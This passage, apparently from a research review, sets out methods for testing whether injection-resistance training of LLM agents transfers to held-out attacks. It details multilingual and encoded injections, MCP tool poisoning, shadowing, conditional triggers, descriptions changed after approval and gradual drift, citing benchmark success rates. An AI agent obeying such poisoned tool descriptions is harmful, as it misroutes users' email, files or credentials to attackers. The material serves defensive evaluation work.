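A model may also recognise injections in a language that a defence has never covered. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe that reads the internal activity of Qwen3-8B to tell whether the agent has been exposed to an injection. The probe was trained on English runs of AgentDojo and had an AUC of 0.975 on English and 0.940 on a Chinese translation. This suggests that the model represents injections similarly in both languages, which would be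 necessary for training in one to carry over to the other. But a model can recognise an injection without resisting it, as the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5 showed.

Training in one language can also make a model less safe in others. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes work in which fine-tuning on a little toxic text had this effect. In another study it covers, teaching a model a language with little available text weakened its refusals, even though the data was harmless. A developer who adds Finnish examples to fix a Finnish weakness should therefore test English again.

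*ToolHazard* (2026) reports that training a Qwen3-8B agent on three injection strategies cut the attack success rate on three unseen strategies from 37.2% to 26.9%. None of the unseen strategies used encoded or non-English instructions.

### Harmless foreign text as a control

A model could resist every Finnish attack by ignoring all Finnish tool descriptions, including harmless ones. The test therefore needs harmless descriptions in the same languages as the attacks, to distinguish reliance on this surface pattern from source discipline.

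| What the model learned in English-only training | Finnish attack it can read | Harmless Finnish description |
|---|---|---|
| To spot English attack wording | Succeeds about as often as before training | Follows it |
| To distrust unfamiliar-looking text | Fails | Ignores it |
| Source discipline | Fails | Follows it |

The harmless descriptions should contain firm instructions, such as a required date format. Suppose the original model follows that format in 85 of 100 Finnish descriptions and the trained model follows it in 40. If the trained model still follows the English versions as often as the original does, it has learned to ignore more instructions because they are in Finnish, even if it scores well against attacks.

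The result from the original model matters because instruction-following varies unpredictably between languages. *Imperative Interference* (2026) describes an instruction that Claude Haiku always followed in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini did the reverse. Translation can also change the instruction itself. The Mandarin version of another instruction added bold to a word, and Haiku followed that version more often. Testers should use many different instructions per language and have a fluent speaker compare the versions.

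Existing detectors already flag some harmless non-English text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that a scanner for a payment system raised six false alarms in a test on harmless text, two of them on Hebrew policy documents. Invisible characters also have legitimate uses, and Graves points out that some Indic scripts and many emoji depend on them. The control set should therefore include a few descriptions in those scripts.

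Encodings need somewhat different controls. An honest provider has little reason to encode instructions for using a tool, so a developer might reasonably have the application remove encoded instructions, and a model that ignored them would lose little. But a description may include a Base64 string as an example of the data a tool accepts, and the agent should still handle that correctly. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a safety filter for agents, pairs risky examples with harmless ones disguised in the same way. One of its harmless Base64 messages is a greeting that the user wants decoded. A tester could build similar pairs for tool descriptions, matching the encoding and length so that a model can't identify the attack from the disguise alone.

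## Testing conditional instructions and instructions aimed at other tools

A conditional attack can fail because its condition never came true, and an attack aimed at another tool can fail because the agent had no reason to use that tool. Similarly, an encoded attack can fail because the model never decoded it. In these cases the agent has not resisted anything, so a tester who only counts successful attacks will give the training too much credit.

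### Why the two families overlap

Suppose a weather tool's description contains an instruction to send all emails to a different address. The instruction is shadowing because it concerns the email tool, and it is also conditional because it has no effect until the agent sends an email.

Nearly every shadowing attack has a built-in condition like this. The exceptions are orders to call the other tool immediately, whatever the user asked for. Conditional instructions can also target the tool whose description contains them. For example, a `read_file` description can contain an order about `read_file` itself that applies only when the user mentions an invoice.

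A tester can hold out shadowing fairly easily, because the training set can still include conditions that concern only the poisoned tool. To hold out conditional instructions, the tester also has to remove almost all the shadowing attacks, because those contain conditions too. Otherwise the model will still train on many conditions.

### The three types in MCPTox

For each case in MCPTox, Wang and colleagues had language models write a normal user request and a poisoned tool for one of 45 real MCP servers. They then checked by hand that one of the server's legitimate tools could carry out the malicious action. An attack succeeds only if the agent uses a legitimate tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned description.

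The table shows the three types of attack, with a harmless order standing in for the malicious one.

| Type | Harmless example | Cases | Average ASR in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit-trigger hijacking | The user asks for the time. The clock tool's description says to check the weather first. | 224 | 36.7% |
| Implicit-trigger hijacking | The user asks for a new file. An unrelated tool's description says to check the weather before creating any file. | 548 | 26.7% |
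| Implicit-trigger parameter tampering | The user asks for an email with the subject "Lunch". An unrelated tool's description says every subject should be "Hello". | 725 | 46.7% |

The paper reports 1,348 cases, but these counts add up to 1,497. The average for explicit triggers is also doubtful, because the paper's scores for individual models average about 31%. The ranking is the same either way. Wang and colleagues suggest that parameter tampering works best because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted, so little looks out of place.

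All three attack types in MCPTox have a condition and make the agent misuse a legitimate tool, so the benchmark can't be used to test conditions separately from shadowing. That would require new cases, such as the `read_file` order about invoices. A tester could still train a model on the two kinds of hijacking and hold out parameter tampering, to find out whether resistance to unwanted calls carries over to altered arguments.

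The model scores are from 2025 and are now outdated. The average attack success rate (ASR) across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent simply carried on with the user's request.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, ran 379 MCPTox cases on ten open-weight models and found success rates between 1.8% and 20.8%. DeepSeek V3 appears in both studies. Its ASR was between 33% and 66% on the three types in 2025, even without the extra override wording that Wang and colleagues also tried, but at most 20.8% in the later study. At least part of this difference must come from how each team selected, ran or scored the cases, so the lower rates are not clear evidence of progress. Anyone using MCPTox to test a trained model therefore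 has to run the original model too, rather than use published scores as the baseline.

Wang and colleagues also put InjecAgent attacks, which were designed for tool outputs, into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. With reasoning turned off, the rates were 0% and 14.0%. They argue that the InjecAgent attacks did worse because a tool description is one of many, while a tool output is the newest text in the context, and because these attacks include no instruction on when to act.

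The missing condition may well matter, but the two sets of attacks also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't include the same attacks in tool outputs. Syed and Yasaei found that attacks modelled on MCPTox worked better in descriptions than in outputs, so descriptions aren't simply a weaker place for an attack. A developer who copies old tool-output attacks into descriptions may therefore get an ASR near zero from a model with no particular resistance to tool poisoning.

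### When the poisoned tool is never called

*MCP-ITP* focuses on implicit poisoning, in which the agent never needs to call the poisoned tool. It automatically rewrote the 548 implicit-hijacking cases from MCPTox. Across 12 model settings, the rewritten attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the originals.

GPT-3.5-turbo had one of the largest increases, from 48.2% to 84.2%. But Wang and colleagues had measured only 1.2% for that model on the original attacks of this type. The gap is more surprising because the two papers share authors, and it is another reason to rerun the baseline.

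These attacks can work even if the application stops the poisoned tool from running. Syed and Yasaei presented poisoned descriptions as catalogue entries for tools the agent couldn't call. The attack success rate fell from 53.3% to 25.5% in models marketed for agent use and from 46.1% to 26.3% in general-purpose models.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of attacks and defences, notes that revoking only the malicious server's permissions doesn't stop shadowing, because the harmful call goes to a trusted server. A tester therefore has to check every call the agent makes, including calls to trusted tools.

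An attack can fail even when the agent calls the poisoned tool. *MCP-ITP* records whether the agent ignored the poisoned tool, called it directly, or did something else. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-235B had an ASR of only 16.5%, but it ignored the poisoned tool in just 29.8% of runs and called it directly in the other 53.7%.

A direct call doesn't give the attacker the intended result, but the poisoned description has still changed what the agent does. If training only turned successful attacks into direct calls, the ASR would fall to zero even though the provider still influenced the agent. Direct calls are weaker evidence of this influence when the trigger is explicit, because a user who asks for the time gives the agent a good reason to call a clock tool.

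### Tool transfer and mixed attacks

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 attacks in 12 categories. The attacks use misleading tool names, promotional or poisoned descriptions, requests for unnecessary arguments, deceptive tool outputs and poisoned documents. Seven of the categories combine attack types.

One of these mixtures uses tool transfer, in which one tool's output sends the agent to a second tool that does the harm. In this benchmark, the second tool asks for information it doesn't need. The combined attack succeeded 53.75% of the time on average, compared with 76.5% for the unnecessary request alone. Tool transfer resembles shadowing because one tool steers the agent's use of another, but the instruction arrives in a tool's output rather than its description. Resisting tool transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist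 shadowing in descriptions.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a poisoned description succeeded 20.2% of the time, a tool output that impersonated the user succeeded 45.7%, and the two together succeeded 56.1%. They say that the parts of a mixed attack reinforce each other, but two attempts will usually beat one even if neither helps the other. If the two parts worked independently on each model, we would expect the mixture to succeed about 60% of the time on average, which is slightly more than it did.

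Some combined attacks succeeded less often than one of their parts did alone. A fake error message succeeded 39.2% of the time by itself but 30.4% of the time with a promotional description, probably because the agent first had to choose the promoted tool over a legitimate one.

Mixed attacks make a poor held-out family. A model trained on one part might resist the mixture, or the mixture might fail because the agent never reached the second part. The tester should measure each part separately first.

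None of these benchmarks trained an agent to resist attacks and then tested it on a held-out attack family. Their scores show how hard the attacks were for particular models to resist and can help developers choose test cases, but they provide no evidence of transfer.

### Pairing each attack with a run without the condition

Suppose a poisoned `read_file` description tells the agent to open a different file whenever the user mentions an invoice. The tester should run each request with and without the mention of an invoice, using both the poisoned and the clean description in each case. The invented numbers below show how many times in 100 runs the agent opens the attacker's file.

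| Description | Model | Invoice mentioned | No invoice mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Before training | 45 | 2 |
| Poisoned | After training | 5 | 2 |
| Clean | Either | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the attack depends on the condition. If the agent had opened the attacker's file 45 times in both columns, it would have been following the instruction whether or not the condition was met, and the case would have been testing an unconditional instruction. The clean runs check that the agent doesn't open that file for some other reason. Syed and Yasaei ran a similar control with the same tools but no malicious instruction, and the agents never made the malicious call.

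The tester should also record how often the agent opens the file the user wanted. A trained model might stop using `read_file` whenever its description contains a suspicious condition, even when the user hasn't mentioned an invoice. The attack success rate would then be low, but an attacker could still disable the tool by adding such a condition.

In this example, the tester controls the condition by changing the request. In a shadowing attack, the condition is often something the agent does. If we assume that the attack never succeeds unless the condition is met, then

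$$\text{ASR} = f \times s$$

where $f$ is the share of runs in which the condition is met and $s$ is the attack success rate in those runs. Training should lower $s$, but it can also lower $f$ by accident.

Suppose the attack changes the recipient whenever the agent sends an email. Before training, the agent sends an email in 80 of 100 runs and the attack succeeds in 40. After training, the agent sends an email in only 40 of 100 runs and the attack succeeds in 20. The ASR has halved, from 40% to 20%, because the model has become worse at sending emails. It is no better at resisting the instruction, since the attack still succeeds in half the runs where the agent sends an email.

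Comparing only the runs where the condition was met can also mislead, because the trained agent may send emails only in the easier tasks. A better method is to record one run until the agent needs to send the email, then give both models this history and let each choose the next call.

### Varying when the condition is met

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied when a condition was met in a 20-step task. The poisoned description told the agent to use the attacker's tool when specific corrupted text appeared in another tool's output. The researchers placed the text at one step per run and did 20 runs for each step from 2 to 20.

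On Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack failed from the start. On Qwen-2.5-72B, it sometimes succeeded in the early steps, but its success rate soon fell to almost zero. Neither model had been trained to resist it, so a success rate near zero at step 15 on a model with that training may not be an improvement.

The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a few words that mentioned the corrupted text. With these words added, Qwen-2.5-7B followed the malicious instruction around 90% of the time, even at the steps where the attack was weakest. The words may have done more than draw attention to the text, but the model evidently had no settled tendency to reject the instruction. It had probably just failed to connect the text with the condition.

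A tester can check for this without mentioning the attack. An honest `read_file` description might include an instruction to ask for a page range if a document is longer than 100 pages. The tester introduces such a document at the step where the attack's condition would be met and records whether the agent asks. The honest condition should be about as easy to notice as the malicious one.

| Was the attack's condition met? | Does the agent follow the honest rule at that step? | What a failed attack tells the tester |
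|---|---|---|
| No | Doesn't matter | Nothing about resistance |
| Yes | Rarely | The agent may have missed the condition |
| Yes | Usually | The agent probably noticed the condition and ignored the instruction |

Short tests can't reveal much about how a model handles conditions that are met late in a task. In MCPTox, the user's first request already sets up the condition, and Syed and Yasaei allowed at most five rounds of tool calls. A model could do well on both tests and still follow an instruction whose condition is met an hour into a task. The tester should include early, middle and late conditions and report the results for each separately, along with the original model's results at the same steps.

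### Varying which tool carries the instruction

Suppose the user asks the agent to read `notes/meeting.txt` and email a summary to a colleague. An attacker who wants to change the recipient could put an instruction to do so in the description of `read_file`, which the agent needs for this task, or in the description of a weather tool, which it doesn't need.

A model might learn to ignore any tool that is irrelevant to the request. It would then resist the instruction in the weather tool but follow the same instruction in `read_file`. A model with source discipline would resist both, because neither tool's provider has the right to choose who receives the user's email. The tester should therefore run both versions with the same wording and recipient.

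Syed and Yasaei's 24 shadowing cases fall into two groups. In some, the user's task naturally calls for the tool with the poisoned description, and in others that tool only supplies a background rule. Their main results combine the two groups, so readers can't tell from those results which was harder to resist.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, tested the less relevant kind of attack in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. They poisoned the least used 40% or so of the tools to make the agent misuse common ones, such as a tool for sending money. Attacks still succeeded fairly often under each of five existing defences, none of which involved training the agent.

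The agent also completed most of the users' tasks while under attack, so a user might notice nothing wrong. In shadowing tests, completing the task therefore isn't a sign of resistance, because an agent can send the summary to the right colleague and also send a copy to the attacker.

### Legitimate guidance about other tools

A model could resist every attack in this family by rejecting any instruction that links one tool to another. Testers should check for this by giving the agent similar instructions from people entitled to give them. For example, the user might say, "Whenever you email a summary, copy my assistant," or the developer might require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before any bank transfer.

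The trained model should follow these instructions as often as the original model did, but it should ignore an instruction to copy someone in that comes from a weather tool's description. If the trained model also stops copying in the user's assistant, it has learned to distrust a type of instruction, regardless of the source.

Tests of providers' own tool descriptions also need harmless controls. Shi and colleagues point out that many references to other tools are harmless. For two-step verification, for example, the description of a bank-transfer tool may require the agent to use a verification tool first. This is harmless because it sets a condition for using the bank's own tool.

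The correct behavior is less clear if only the verification tool's description says to use it before every transfer, because one provider is then setting a rule for another provider's tool. The agent should follow the rule if the developer or the bank also requires verification. Otherwise, the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as correct, and the best response may be for the agent to ask the user.

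Harmless conditional instructions can look very similar to malicious ones. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to inspect tool descriptions before the agent saw them. It caught every attack of five ordinary injection types with no false alarms, but missed all the *SEAL* attacks, which resemble normal advice about handling errors. The control set should therefore include harmless conditional advice, such as a translation tool's instruction to use it when a document is in a language the user can't read.

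### Evidence from resistance-trained models

Zhou and colleagues also tested conditional descriptions on a SecAlign version of Llama-3.1-8B. SecAlign trains models to resist instructions inserted into ordinary text, so this model had not been trained against poisoned tool descriptions with conditions. The attacks were stronger than the plain ones in the timing experiment because the researchers had optimised them to work at different steps.

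SecAlign lowered the ASR by an average of 1.92 percentage points when the condition was a piece of corrupted text, and by an average of 11.54 points when it was a contradiction between tool outputs. The individual scores are consistent with 52 cases of each kind. If there were 52, the training stopped one more attack in the first group and six more in the second, and three of the six came from a single scenario, about film recommendations.

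This is evidence of poor transfer, but the condition may not be the cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble because the attacks present the malicious tool as a way to fix an error, so using it seems to serve the user's task. The attacks were also in tool descriptions, which SecAlign's training doesn't cover. Running the same attack without its condition, on both versions of the model, would help separate these explanations.

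*Defusing Explosive Prompts* isolates the effect of delay somewhat better. Some of its delayed injections got past Meta-SecAlign-70B when the immediate ones did not. However, the delayed injections were in untrusted data, not in tool descriptions.

The evidence on shadowing is even weaker. Zhou and colleagues tried to make the agent call the malicious tool, so their results don't show whether SecAlign helps against instructions aimed at other tools.

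A direct test would train one model on unconditional orders about the poisoned tool itself, and a second on those orders plus conditional ones, with the same number of training examples and the same clean descriptions for each. Both would then be tested on shadowing attacks, in which one tool's description gives instructions about another tool. If the second model resisted shadowing much better, the conditional examples would probably be the reason. If both models resisted conditional orders about the poisoned tool but still let a weather tool redirect the user's email, they would not have learned that a provider has authority only over its own tool.

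## Testing descriptions that change after approval

In a conditional attack, the malicious text is in the description from the start but takes effect later. A provider can also add the malicious text after approval. For example, it can publish a `read_file` tool with an accurate description and, after people approve it, replace the description with one that directs the agent to the user's login keys. Even a careful review of the first version would have found nothing wrong.

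A test of this attack must first specify what the model receives, because a model that receives only the new description cannot detect that it has changed.

### From approval to the model's context

In this attack, a user or administrator approves a tool, the provider then changes its description, the client fetches the new tool list, and the application puts the new text in the model's context.

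MCP allows a server's tools to change over time. Under the current MCP specification, a server that supports change notices should send one whenever its tool list changes. The notice doesn't identify the tool or the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), clients receive these notices only if they ask for them.

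According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for its official TypeScript development kit, an honest server built with the kit automatically sends the change notice, even if the developer edits only a description. But a malicious provider controls the server and can leave the notice out, in which case the client picks up the change at its next routine refresh. The server also sets a suggested time, now included with every tool list, for which the client can keep using its saved copy. An example from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets it to five minutes.

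The specification doesn't require clients to keep to (pin) the version the user approved, or to ask for approval again after a change. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists changes since November 2025, includes neither requirement, and the accepted and final proposals in the protocol's index don't cover them either. One proposal, SEP-1766, would make servers publish a digest (a short fingerprint) of every tool so that clients could detect changes. It was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for software that already does something similar.

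Under the same specification, applications should ask users to confirm operations, but users are then approving a call, not the tool's description. Shen and colleagues reported in March that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

An administrator who approves a server's tools may also have reviewed a different list from the one an employee later receives, because the specification lets a server offer different tools depending on the client's credentials.

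### What the model sees after a reload

Here, a session means one continuous conversation with the model. The July release removed sessions from the protocol, but the model still works in conversations. What it can detect depends on whether the description changes during a conversation.

Clients differ in how they handle a tool description that changes during a session. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, a change to the code editor Zed by Torstein Sørnes and Agus Zubiaga, reloads tools as soon as a notice of a change arrives. On the forum of the coding assistant Cursor, users complain in *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* that the client does not act on the notice. Such a client passes a new description to the model only after a restart.

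Even a client that reloads at once can present the change in several ways.

| What the application does | What the model can see |
|---|---|
| Waits for the next session | Only the new description |
| Replaces the old list in the context | The new description and the model's own earlier calls |
| Adds the new list and keeps the old one | Both descriptions |
| Replaces the list and adds a change notice | The new description, its earlier calls and a statement that something changed |

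In the second row, the old description is gone but traces of it remain. If the model opened three files with relative paths before the reload, those calls contradict a new description under which the tool has always needed a full path. A tester therefore has to log the model's whole context before and after the reload, not just when the server changed the text.

### Replacement between sessions

In the simplest test, the tester runs a session with the honest description, closes the session, swaps in the poisoned description and starts a new session. If nothing carries over from the first session, the model's input in the second is the same as if the provider had poisoned the description from the start. The model therefore gives each possible response the same probability in both cases, and training cannot make it treat them differently.

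This test is equivalent to ordinary tool poisoning. If the replacement text is a direct order, the result belongs with the direct orders, and if it is in Finnish, the result belongs with the other Finnish attacks. The invented transfer matrix earlier has a column for descriptions changed after approval. That column measures a separate attack family only if the model could see the change. Otherwise it repeats the results for whatever style the new text uses.

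Running the swap is still a useful check on the application. The tester compares the attack success rate (ASR) after the swap with the ASR for the same description poisoned from the start. If the rates differ by more than chance, the model's context probably wasn't the same in both tests. The client may have kept using its saved copy of the old description, which would make the model look resistant. Or the agent may have a memory feature that saved notes about how the tool used to work, which would make the change partly visible to the model.

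The benign control is an honest update to the tool description between sessions, such as a new date format. The measure is how often the agent uses the new format, compared with an agent that has only seen the updated description. A lower rate may also come from the client or the agent's memory.

### Replacement during a session

When both versions of a tool's description are in context, the model could learn to compare them, a skill specific to this attack family. The obvious test is to let the agent make a few successful calls to `read_file`, change the description, and then have the user ask for another file.

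A late replacement differs from an ordinary poisoned description in that it contradicts an earlier version and arrives after other messages and calls. To separate the effects of these two differences, the tester needs a third condition in which `read_file` is missing from the list at first and then appears, already poisoned, at the same step as the replacement. For that comparison, the user's earlier requests must not need the tool. The invented numbers below show how often the agent opens the attacker's file in 100 runs.

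| Poisoned description | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present from the start | 40 | 18 |
| Appears late, with no earlier version | 42 | 20 |
| Replaces an honest version that stays in context | 41 | 5 |

Here the training helps about as much with descriptions replaced after approval as with the original ones, and the trained model also makes good use of the old version by comparing it with the new one. If the last figure were 19, the model would have gained nothing from that comparison. If it were 35, the training would have largely failed to carry over to replaced descriptions, perhaps because the tool's earlier good behaviour made the model trust it more.

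A model with source discipline usually doesn't need to compare a tool's new description with the old one. For example, the provider of `read_file` has no right to choose the user's file under either version. The old version matters more when the user has left a choice open, such as where to save a summary. If the default location in the description changes from the project folder to an outside server during the session, the agent has a reason to ask before it saves anything.

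An honest provider can also change a default, so a change is only a reason for caution. A model that distrusts every change is relying on a surface pattern. To test for this, the benign control replaces one honest description with another at the same step. For example, the provider's code might now need full paths instead of relative ones. If the original model adopts the new form in 90 of 100 runs and the trained model in only 50, the training has taught the model to keep following the first description it read, and its calls with relative paths will fail.

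Honest updates can look suspicious. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, a tool that runs a weekly report is changed to also email it. The provider may well describe its own tool that way, but a user who only wanted to run the report might not want it sent to anyone. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the agent should go ahead or ask the user first.

An honest change notice may also ask the model to interrupt the user's task. Under MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a small vendor's proposal, the server notifies the model when its tool definitions are out of date. After a minor change, the model mentions at a natural pause that the user could reconnect. After a breaking change, it stops and asks them to reconnect. A model trained to ignore such notices would keep making calls that no longer work. The tester should run both honest and poisoned updates with and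 without a notice, using the same notice for each so that the model can't use it to distinguish them.

A developer could train this skill using preference optimisation with both versions of the tool description in the context. About half the examples should be honest updates, where the preferred call follows the new description. But to find out whether ordinary resistance training carries over, the developer has to reserve all examples with changed descriptions for the test.

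### Gradual edits

A provider can also poison a description in small steps. Shen and colleagues call this gradual behaviour drift, where no single change looks suspicious but together the changes make a harmless tool malicious. For example, one edit to `read_file` adds an optional field for error reports, a second makes the field compulsory, and a third adds an instruction to include the project's settings in every report. An honest provider might make any one of these changes, but after all three, the agent sends those settings to the provider on every call.

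If a tool's description changes through small edits between sessions, the model reads only the latest version, so the earlier ones can't help or mislead it. They do matter to the reviewer, who may approve each edit because it changes so little. Comparing every new version with the one first approved would make the overall change easier to see. If the edits all happen within one session, the model might be able to recognize the pattern.

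The tester first has to confirm that each edit is harmless alone, by applying each one separately to the original description and then applying all of them together. In the example, asking for settings in the error reports may be harmful even without the other two edits. If the attack succeeds nearly as often with that edit alone as with all three, the case is effectively a single poisoned edit.

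For a valid case, the main measure is the ASR after each edit. Suppose it is 0%, 1% and 30% after three edits before training, and 0%, 1% and 28% afterwards. Training has made little difference to the finished attack, but a tester who stopped after the second edit would see an ASR of 1% and think the model's resistance was nearly perfect. The tester should also run the final version with and without the earlier ones in context, to find out whether seeing the history helps the model resist the attack.

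The benign control is a series of legitimate edits that matches the malicious series in number and size. For example, the edits might add an optional page range, then make it compulsory, then change its format. The agent should follow the latest version at every step. If it follows the first edit but increasingly ignores later ones, it has learned to distrust tools that change often.

### What toolkits have measured

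Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, built a toolkit for attacking MCP agents and ran most of its attacks ten times each. Changing a description after installation succeeded eight times. Instructions in a description to add, delete, modify or read files succeeded nine or ten times.

Eight successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%, so they aren't evidence that a changed description works less well than one poisoned from the start. The attacks also differed in what they told the agent to do, and there is no version of the same attack without the change. The rate doesn't separate changes made between sessions from changes made during one. The result shows that changing a description after approval can work, but not whether the agent could have noticed anything.

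The toolkit also gives each attack an overall efficacy score. This one scores only 1.67, compared with 10 for the highest, and it scores lower than similar attacks mostly because its effects are rated as not lasting. That seems odd, since the attack would normally stay in place until somebody noticed it. The score is also of little use for judging how well a model resists.

None of the resistance-training experiments discussed in earlier sections replaced a description partway through a run. Their results can apply to changes between sessions, where the model sees an ordinary poisoned description, but they can't show whether a trained model would compare two versions or still accept an honest update.

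### Hashes, pinning and renewed approval

The model can't tell from a tool's description whether anyone approved that text. The client can check this with a content hash, a short string computed from the text that almost always changes if even one character does. The client stores the hash when the user approves the tool and compares it with a new hash at every reload. If the two differ, the client can block the tool or ask for approval again before the model reads the new description.

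Whether a hash check catches a changed description depends on what the hash covers. The hash in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* covers a tool's description and its schema, so it would catch an instruction moved from one to the other. In jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project, pinning only what the approval dialog showed caught one of eight changes. Those eight cases don't show how often real attacks would get through, but the problem is plausible, because Rashidi's invisible text reached the model without appearing in the approval view.

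A hash check flags ordinary updates as well as attacks. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes a routine package upgrade that set off three alerts because the maintainer had reworded three descriptions. It recommends sending changes that come with a new version number for renewed approval instead of treating them as security incidents. This keeps the alerts manageable, but an attacker can raise the version number too, so someone still has to read the new text. A reviewer who sees many harmless rewordings may also stop reading them closely.

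A hash also doesn't help when the description was poisoned before the first approval, because the client stores the hash of the poisoned text and finds no change at each reload.

A tool can become malicious without any change to its description. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, gives the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. If the provider changes only the code, the metadata's hash stays the same and the model reads the same description. Checking the hash or training the model to resist poisoned descriptions can't help in this case, so the user has to rely on limits to what the tool's code can access.

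The client's checks and the model's training need separate scores. With pinning on, the client may block every replaced description, so the attack success rate (ASR) could be zero even if the model would have followed the poisoned ones. The tester should measure the model with these checks off, then the whole system with them on. Suppose reviewers approve 30 of 100 poisoned updates and the agent follows 12 of those 30. The system's ASR is 12%, but the model's ASR on the updates it read is 40%. The approved updates are also likely to be the subtler ones, so a model that does well on all 100 with the checks off may do worse on the 30 that reviewers approved.

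## Finding out whether the model learned patterns or sources

A model that resists a held-out attack family may have learned to judge instructions by their source, or it may have learned a surface pattern that the family shares with the training attacks. Testing more attacks may not settle which, because the tester also needs to see how the model responds when the same text comes from someone entitled to give the instruction. The tester can present identical text from sources with and without that authority, then vary the wording while keeping the source fixed.

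### Varying the source and the wording

Suppose `read_file` has an optional setting called `mode`, and the test instruction is to set it to `archive` on every call. The provider of `read_file` is allowed to require this, so the model should comply when the instruction is in that tool's own description. The provider of a weather tool has no authority over `read_file`, so the model should ignore the same instruction in the weather tool's description. Both sources are tool descriptions, so the tester can change who wrote the instruction without changing the kind of place it appears in. Listing the tools in the opposite order in half the runs balances out any effect of order.

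The tester also writes two versions of the instruction. The plain version reads like ordinary documentation. The attack-like version specifies the same setting but has features common in the training attacks, such as capital letters and a claim of urgency.

The invented numbers below show how many times in 100 runs the agent uses the setting. The first row is the original model, and the other four are models that training might produce.

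| Model | `read_file`, plain | `read_file`, attack-like | Weather tool, plain | Weather tool, attack-like | Source effect | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96 | 94 | 46 | 50 | 47 | −1 |
| Learned wording | 94 | 10 | 44 | 4 | 28 | 62 |
| Learned sources | 95 | 93 | 5 | 3 | 90 | 2 |
| Learned some of each | 95 | 93 | 49 | 5 | 67 | 23 |
| Distrusts every description | 20 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

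Let $F$ be the rate at which the agent follows the instruction, with $A$ for the authorised source, $U$ for the unauthorised one, $P$ for plain wording and $L$ for attack-like wording. Then

$$\text{source effect} = \frac{F_{AP} + F_{AL}}{2} - \frac{F_{UP} + F_{UL}}{2}$$

$$\text{wording effect} = \frac{F_{AP} + F_{UP}}{2} - \frac{F_{AL} + F_{UL}}{2}$$

The model that learned wording ignores the `read_file` provider's instructions whenever they are in capitals, and still follows the weather tool's instructions almost half the time when its description is calmly worded. The model that learned sources has a large source effect and almost no wording effect. A small wording effect alone doesn't show that a model learned sources, because the model that distrusts every description has one too.

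The fourth row is the easiest to misjudge because its source effect is large, at 67 points, even though the weather tool still controls `read_file` in about half the runs when the wording is plain. This model has learned little beyond rejecting attack-like wording from other tools. Testers should therefore report all four rates along with the two effects.

An ordinary attack test includes only the attack-like instruction from the weather tool. All four trained models score between 2% and 5% on it, so it can't be used to tell them apart. With 100 runs per combination, the 95% confidence interval for either effect is at most about ±8 points, easily narrow enough to separate these rows.

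### The same sentence in two roles

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the source half of this test. In each of 50 prompts, the system message told the model to refuse a certain kind of request, such as one for specific investment advice, and the user then made that request. The researchers added one sentence telling the model to ignore the constraints, either at the end of the system message or at the start of the user's message, so that its role changed but its position in the text hardly did.

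The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the system message. After fine-tuning on data based on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively, so the difference shrank from 26 points to less than one.

The fine-tuned model would look nearly perfect in an ordinary attack test, which would include only the user's version. But the system version is an odd instruction, because the developer sets a rule and cancels it in the same message, so a model that sticks to the stricter rule isn't clearly wrong. The result is better evidence that the training made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to the source of an instruction than that its answers were mistaken. The researchers also used only one wording, so we can't measure how much the wording matters.

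### Two shortcuts and their repair

Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the user's text could be read either as data for the system's task or as a separate instruction. For example, the system message asks the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user's text is a question. The model should classify the question, not answer it. The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising attack wording.

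The table shows the percentage of attacks from two online games that the model responded to correctly. In these attacks, players try to extract the system prompt or make a password checker let them in.

| Attack set | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with swapped examples | Fine-tuned with a position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
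| TensorTrust extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 | 62 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 | 37 |

The first fine-tuned model did well on the Gandalf attacks, but it had learned a shortcut: it obeyed certain kinds of task regardless of which message they came from. For example, it obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, apparently because similar tasks had appeared in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with the model still expected to follow the system message, removed much of this problem.

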